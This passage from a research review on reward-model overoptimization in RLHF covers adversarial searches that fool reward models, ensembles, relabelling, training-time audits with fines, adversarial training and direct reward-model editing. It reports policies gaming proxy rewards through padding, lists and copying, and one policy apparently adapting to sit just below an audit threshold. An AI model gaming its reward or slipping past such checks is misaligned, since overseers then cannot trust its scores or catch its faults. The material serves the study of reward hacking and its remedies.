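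With real preference data, policies then kept improving on the starting model, as rated by judge models, for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward models. In the experiment with a gold model, the gold reward declined very little, but its peak was only slightly higher than before.

This is some of the best evidence that errors on strange answers contribute to the decline, because removing such errors delayed it. But they don't seem to limit how good the policy can get. If they did, removing them should have raised the peak much more. Ordinary error may set the height of the peak instead.

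Even the delay does not show that policies had been using exploits like the ones the attack found. Every added pair trained the reward model to score an answer very unlike the base policy's below an ordinary one, which could discourage a policy from moving far in any direction, much as a KL penalty does. RRM, a method that adds comparisons with random answers to other prompts, also made training more stable. Those random answers never succeeded as attacks, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on adversarial examples. Training with the adversarial pairs was still much more stable than training with RRM, which suggests that the kind of unusual answer matters too.

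The repair covers only a few kinds of error. The attack can't find an error that both reward models make, and a reward model that resists this attack after two rounds may fail against a different one, as many defences for image classifiers have done. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs also made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted because the attack's answers were not very diverse. The procedure took 672 hours of GPU time, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

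### An almost impossible string

Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring inputs without using a language model to write them. They used a faster version of an attack that finds text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. The search repeatedly swaps individual tokens in a string, using the reward model's gradients to shortlist promising replacements. Best-of-n sampling and PPO don't use these gradients. They ran the search for 1,000 iterations against Starling, the 7-billion-parameter reward model, on strings of 133 tokens.

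The best string scored about 2.24, while the base policy, a Llama chat model, apparently averaged −0.33. But the string's probability under the base policy was about 1 in $10^{582}$, a natural log-probability of −1,339.7. That is roughly 10 nats per token, about the same as picking tokens at random from Llama's 32,000-token vocabulary.

Suppose that a policy gives this string a small share α of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy, which gives it with probability q. Its KL divergence is then approximately α ln(α/q). With α = 1%,

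$$\mathrm{KL} \approx 0.01 \times (\ln 0.01 + 1339.7) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

and the average reward rises by 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33), or about 0.026. The signs printed in the paper are wrong. They would make the KL negative, which is impossible, and give a gain of 0.019. The stated results of 13.35 nats and 0.0257 follow from the signs used here.

This is a poor use of KL. If the rewards are normally distributed, exponential tilting could raise the average reward by about five standard deviations with the same 13.35 nats. The string is as rare as any adversarial image, but a policy under a KL penalty would gain almost nothing by using it.

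The search maximized the reward alone, so it could easily have missed strings with slightly lower scores and much higher probabilities. The answers that Bukharin and colleagues found may be of this kind. They did not report the KL divergence of their attacking policies, but a made-up example gives a rough idea of its size. If the base policy leaves out any given punctuation mark 1% of the time and an answer needs 20 of them, a policy that always leaves them out has a KL divergence of 20 × ln 100, or about 92 nats, from the base policy.

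Best-of-n sampling could never get that far, but reinforcement learning could, because training can gradually strengthen a single habit such as dropping punctuation. The policies that Wang, Du and colleagues trained moved further than that. But a policy will learn the habit only if each step towards it raises the score. The steps towards a string of unrelated tokens don't do this, because the string scores highly only once most of the tokens are in place.

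### If models can manipulate the score

Gao and colleagues did not experiment with models that can manipulate the proxy, leaving that to future work. They thought the trends might change abruptly for such models and advised caution in extrapolating from their results.

One way this could happen is through the base policy. Best-of-n sampling is fairly safe from rare exploits only because the base policy seldom writes them. A more capable model that had learned the reward model's weaknesses might write an exploit one time in ten, and 16 draws would then include at least one exploit 81% of the time. The 2022 curves don't cover such a model, because none of the policies used to produce them had this ability.

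## What do attempts to repair reward models reveal about the cause?

A repair helps only if it removes an error that does damage, so attempts to repair reward models are also tests of what makes the gold reward fall. Researchers have combined several reward models, collected new labels as the policy changed, checked some answers during training, and trained reward models on adversarial examples. The possible causes predict different results:

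| If the fall comes from | Combining reward models | New labels on the policy's latest answers | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance errors that differ between reward models | Helps a lot | Helps somewhat | Helps little |
| Biases that reward models share | Helps little | Helps if annotators don't share the bias | Helps only if the examples show the bias |
| Bad guesses about answers unlike the training data | Helps only if the guesses differ | Helps a lot | Helps somewhat |
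| Weak spots that only a search would find | Helps if the weak spots differ | Helps until the policy finds another | Helps a lot |

Under the adversarial explanation, the cause is weak spots in the reward model, while the other proposed causes are kinds of ordinary error. The predictions overlap when reward models are combined. The 2025 attacks on reward models showed that weak spots can depend on something as minor as the order of the training data, so combining models could remove weak spots as well as chance errors.

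### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. There are three common ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_m$ of m models:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_i r_i, \qquad \text{uncertainty-weighted} = \text{mean} - w \times \text{variance}$$

The weight w sets how much an answer loses when the models disagree about it. The table applies the three rules, with w = 0.5, to made-up scores from five reward models:

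| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Fools one model | 0.2 | 5.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.61 |
| Padded | 0.3 | 1.6, 1.5, 1.7, 1.4, 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.59 |

The mean ranks the answer that one model badly overrates above the sound one, because a single large error outweighs four accurate scores. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules rank these two correctly. But all three rules rank the padded answer highest, because every model overrates it by a similar amount, which leaves little disagreement to penalize.

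Worst-case scoring is powerful when the models' errors are independent. In that case, if five models each badly overrate 5% of answers, all five will overrate about one answer in 3.2 million. A pool of 12,500 answers would have only a 0.4% chance of containing such an answer.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested these rules by rebuilding the 2022 experiment with open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their gold model, which other researchers had trained on human preferences, had 7 billion. Most of their proxies had 44 million parameters. The five members of each ensemble learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

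With best-of-n sampling, reward model ensembles showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500 (8.4 nats) when their scores were combined by worst case or uncertainty weighting. Averaging the models' scores also avoided it with clean labels, but not with flipped ones. Ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped labels, compared with the average single reward model.

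All five members were trained on the same flipped labels, so the ensemble could not correct errors that the labels caused in every member. It could only remove errors that depended on the starting values and the order of the data. Since that was enough to prevent the fall, much of the damage done by a single small reward model must have come from such errors.

The policy also moved towards these errors during training. When PPO optimized mean scores, the variance between ensemble members' scores almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with flipped labels. When it optimized uncertainty-weighted scores, the variance rose only slightly with clean labels and by about 20% with flipped labels.

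Overoptimization was harder to prevent under PPO than under best-of-n sampling. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ensemble rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold reward. In the 2022 runs, by contrast, a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. A small penalty may help more when the ensemble has already removed the errors closest to the base policy.

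Ensembles added to the gains from larger reward models and more data. Ensembles of four or five members performed about equally well, and ensembles of three performed noticeably worse.

### Errors that ensembles share

Coste and colleagues used the gold model both to supply the labels and to judge the result, so any bias in the gold model counted as quality. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preference labels instead and reached a less hopeful conclusion.

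They also varied how different the ensemble members were. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the preference data with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models per task and size. From these they built some ensembles whose members shared a pretrained network and others whose members had different ones.

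The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time. When one model picked the winners, models from the same pretraining run scored them higher than models from other runs did, and this gap persisted at every model size. Fine-tuning a network again with a new seed therefore leaves many of its errors in place.

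In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, single reward models with 3 billion parameters chose summaries that beat the base policy's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble whose members shared pretraining reached 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately reached 90%. A larger T5 reward model trained on the same human labels judged the summaries.

With reinforcement learning, that judge's scores fell as the policy moved further from the base policy. This happened most often with single reward models, and with separately pretrained ensembles it happened only at the smallest size. But scores from a second judge, a PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on those labels, showed more overoptimization. A judge trained on the same labels as the reward models can miss errors that they all learned from those labels.

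Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for the surviving errors in the answers themselves:

| Training goal | What the optimized policy did | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | About half of the answers became lists | About 8% lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike |
| Good Reddit summaries | Summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the post | Preferred summaries only slightly longer, with slightly more copying |
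| Factually accurate news summaries | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers | No preference comparisons used |

These changes appeared with the separately pretrained ensembles and with most or all of their members. As with the padded answer in the first numerical example, every member raised its score, so disagreement gave no warning. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

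Reward models from different developers can share an error. In 2026, Wang, Du and colleagues trained a Qwen policy on the lower of the scores from a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy. Its answers averaged 728 tokens, compared with 420 when they trained it on the Qwen proxy alone. Two language-model judges preferred its answers to the base policy's 61.4% of the time, down from 66.6%. Both proxies gave higher scores to longer answers, so using the lower score did not stop answers from getting longer.

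### New labels as the policy changes

An ensemble of reward models can't detect an error that all its members make. People who label the policy's latest answers might notice the error, and a new reward model can then learn from their labels.

When the policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning predicts a gold reward $\beta d \ln k$ higher than if it covered the same distance in one round. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds about $0.69\beta d$. Of the formula's coefficients, only β, which bends the curve down, affects this gain. Relabelling would therefore not change the shortfall that Gao and colleagues attributed to noise and connected with α.

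The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on their finding that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

Taken literally, the formula is too optimistic. With k rounds, it puts the peak k times further away and k times higher, so four rounds would quadruple the best achievable gold reward. With enough rounds, it also exceeds Mroueh's limit of $\sqrt{2}\,d$ on the average gain. For α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, the limit is 6.4, and the formula passes it at 13 rounds.

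*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested relabelling over four rounds, using a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies with 70 million and 160 million parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter gold model that Coste and colleagues had used. In each round, the researchers collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated the procedure with eight random seeds for most settings.

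In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed above zero even at high KL, as long as training restarted from the base policy in each round. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with every round, but by less each time, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

The researchers also compared ways of using the accumulated labels, which helps separate the effect of fresh labels from the effect of more labels. Training the reward model on only the latest labels, the same number as in the first round, still prevented the collapse. Most of the damage at high KL therefore came from the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers, which labels on those answers corrected. Training on all the labels so far worked even better, especially between 50 and 200 nats, where the extra data and the mix of older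 and newer answers probably both helped.

These runs don't directly test the formula, because the policy returns to the same starting point in every round, so distances don't add up across rounds. The researchers came closer when they started each round from the previous round's policy. That policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. They attributed this to a loss of variety in its answers. If a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, new comparisons add little information and training has few different answers to choose between.

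This is evidence against assuming that the coefficients stay constant once a policy has overoptimized. A developer who waits for quality to fall before collecting new labels may be too late to continue from the same policy. The result doesn't refute the prediction for short rounds, because the formula assumes that each round covers only a small part of the distance. These rounds ran for a fixed 6,000 steps, long enough to pass the peak.

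The fall shrank over successive rounds, as one would expect if the reward model learned something general about unfamiliar answers in each round. If the policy had only moved from one exploit to another, the fall should have stayed about the same size.

### Checking some answers during training

New labels change the reward model between rounds. Wang, Du and colleagues instead checked a sample of the policy's answers against the gold reward during a single run. They called these checks audits and borrowed the design from economic models of tax evasion.

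An answer that escapes an audit earns its proxy reward P. An answer that gets audited earns its gold reward G, minus a fine if the proxy has overrated it by more than a tolerance τ:

$$\text{reward} = G - F \times \max(0,\; P - G - \tau)$$

The researchers varied the audit probability p and the size of the fine F, but kept p × F equal to 1. Suppose an overrated answer has a proxy reward of 3 and a gold reward of 1, and τ is 0.5. With a 2% audit probability and F = 50, it earns 3 if it isn't audited and −74 if it is, an average of 1.46. With a 20% probability and F = 5, it earns 3 or −6.5, an average of 1.10. An accurately rated answer that scores 1.8 on both rewards would lose to it without audits, but earns more on average under both settings.

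They ran all the audits on a Qwen policy with a Qwen proxy for 600 steps. Two Gemma 4 judges then compared the final policies' answers with the base policy's:

| Audit probability | Fine F | Win rate | Share of proxy gain without gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 |

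Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. Each tenfold increase in the audit probability raised the win rate by about 4 percentage points. The researchers think rare, very large fines make training erratic because a few fined answers dominate each update. When they audited 5% of answers but charged no fine, the win rate reached only 68.0%, so the fines seem to have mattered more than the extra gold scores.

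Without audits, the gold reward levelled off but did not fall, so these runs can't show whether audits prevent a fall. Training on the gold reward for every answer raised the final gold reward from 1.67 to 2.24 standard deviations, so the policy trained on the faulty proxy could still have improved when its gold reward levelled off. Auditing 20% of answers closed about two fifths of that gap and about half of the gap in win rate. The win rate is the fairer measure because audited policies train partly on the gold reward.

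Closing the proxy-gold gap did not always improve quality by a matching amount. Rare, severe audits halved the share of proxy gain that came without gold gain but hardly changed the win rate. Penalizing length directly cut answers to an average of 152 tokens and lowered the win rate to 60.4%, below the rate with no intervention.

Wang, Du and colleagues also tried targeted audits, which checked any answer the Qwen proxy scored above the Llama proxy by more than a fixed threshold. They set the threshold to catch 5% of the base policy's answers, but training widened the disagreement between the proxies and the share rose to 8.2%. The trained policy also produced 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than a smooth distribution would have there, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. This difference is too small to rule out chance. If it is real, training was adapting the policy to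 the test for exploitation as well as to the reward model, which is closer to adversarial behaviour than anything in the 2022 curves.

### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training should help most if policies exploit weak spots that ordinary data would never reveal. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested adversarial training on reward models and on two kinds of search-engine model that score a passage's relevance to a query.

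In one repair attempt, researchers altered answers during training and penalized the reward model whenever an altered answer outscored its original. The alterations included misspellings, shuffled words, token swaps chosen using the model's gradients, and unrelated sentences. The researchers also trained the model to keep its judgments when they slightly shifted its internal representation of the text.

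The robustness test used 100 prompts for which every reward model ranked a good answer above three bad ones. It repeatedly edited the bad answers, trying 256 candidate edits at each step, until an edited answer outscored the good one or the test reached 512 steps. The last attack in the table inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer to see whether its score rose.

| Attack on a 3-billion-parameter reward model | Success, ordinary training | Success, adversarial training |
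|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps guided by gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The trained model was harder to fool but far from robust, and its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks barely changed. Training against one type of attack often gave little protection against another. For example, training on shifted internal representations didn't reliably help against inserted sentences.

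They then used reward models of 8 billion parameters to train a policy of the same size. With an adversarially trained reward model, the policy moved less from the base policy, in KL per token, and a language-model judge preferred its answers. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01, it won 46.3% of comparisons against the policy trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 42.6%. With a coefficient of 0.02, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. The rest were ties. These margins of 4 and 6 points are small compared with the 16 and 12 points by which reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward model improved on the untrained policy.

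Tamber and colleagues compared finished policies and didn't plot quality against KL, so their results don't show that quality fell later or by less. The policies trained with the more robust reward model drifted less and gave slightly better answers, as one would expect if the ordinary reward model had been rewarding some strange answers. A more strongly trained version of the reward model had a higher loss on held-out comparisons than the ordinary one but still produced better policies, so greater robustness helped in a way that the held-out comparisons did not measure.

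### Editing the reward model directly

*HARVE* tries to remove a reward model's known weaknesses without further training. Its benchmark consists of 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" one. For 784 of the pairs, two New York attorneys prepared questions and good answers about law, policy and compliance, and a language model rewrote each answer to add one flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. The rewritten answers were on average only 1% longer, so length was little help in telling them apart from the originals. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

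Most reward models turn an answer into a list of numbers h, its internal representation, and compute the score as a weighted sum $w \cdot h$. The researchers collected pairs of good and hacked answers in which the reward model wrongly preferred the hacked one, and averaged the change in h from good to hacked. They repeated this for the three or four kinds of flaw that the reward model handled worst, then removed the part of w that pointed along those average changes.

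For example, suppose w = (1, 0.5), a good answer has h = (2, 0), and a hacked answer has h = (1, 3). Their scores, w·h, are 2.0 and 2.5, so the hacked answer wins. The change from good to hacked is (−1, 3). Removing all of w's component along that change gives w = (1.05, 0.35), and both answers score 2.1. Removing 1.25 times the component gives scores of about 2.13 and 2.00, so the good answer wins. This is probably why the edits the researchers chose always removed 1.1 to 2.5 times the component.

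Editing eight reward models made them prefer the good answer an average of 21.1 percentage points more often on new pairs with the targeted flaws. Fine-tuning on the same examples instead brought much smaller gains. The paper reports that every model also improved on untargeted flaws, but its results show small declines for three of the eight.

The directions were found using at most about 160 examples, yet the edit worked on hundreds of new answers. The reward models had therefore learned systematic preferences that carry over from one answer to the next. These preferences went beyond favoring longer, more elaborate answers. Removing only the direction associated with such answers lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, while removing the full set of directions raised it by 16.7 points.

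The researchers did not optimize a policy against the edited models. Their edit removes weaknesses that people could already specify, and a policy may exploit others.

### How much of the fall the repairs remove

Ensembles and new labels are the only repairs covered here with evidence about the fall itself. In the 2023 experiment with synthetic labels, conservative ensembles eliminated the fall under best-of-n sampling, but under PPO they also needed a small KL penalty. With human labels, ensembles of separately pretrained models removed most of the fall as measured by a reward-model judge, but less of it as measured by an outside judge. Four rounds of new labels removed the collapse at high KL but left a smaller decline.

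Attempts to repair reward models point to two main causes of overoptimization. Small reward models trained on limited data make many chance errors, which differ between models and which optimization finds quickly. Reward models also make bad predictions about answers unlike their training data, a problem that new labels largely fix. An ensemble doesn't help when its members make the same bad predictions, as they did about lists and length.

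The repairs give less evidence about weak spots that only a search would find. An ensemble that stops the fall could have removed either chance errors or weak spots peculiar to one network, and Coste and colleagues did not separate the two. The best evidence comes from the flaws that remained after repair. The behaviours that got past Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles were easy to describe and common to several reward models, and none was gibberish. Adversarial training modestly improved the finished policies, even though the repaired reward model still failed 97% of the time against one kind of attack. If such weak spots had been the main limit on those policies, there should have been either no gain, because the reward model was still so easy to fool, or a much larger gain, because some of its weak spots had been repaired.
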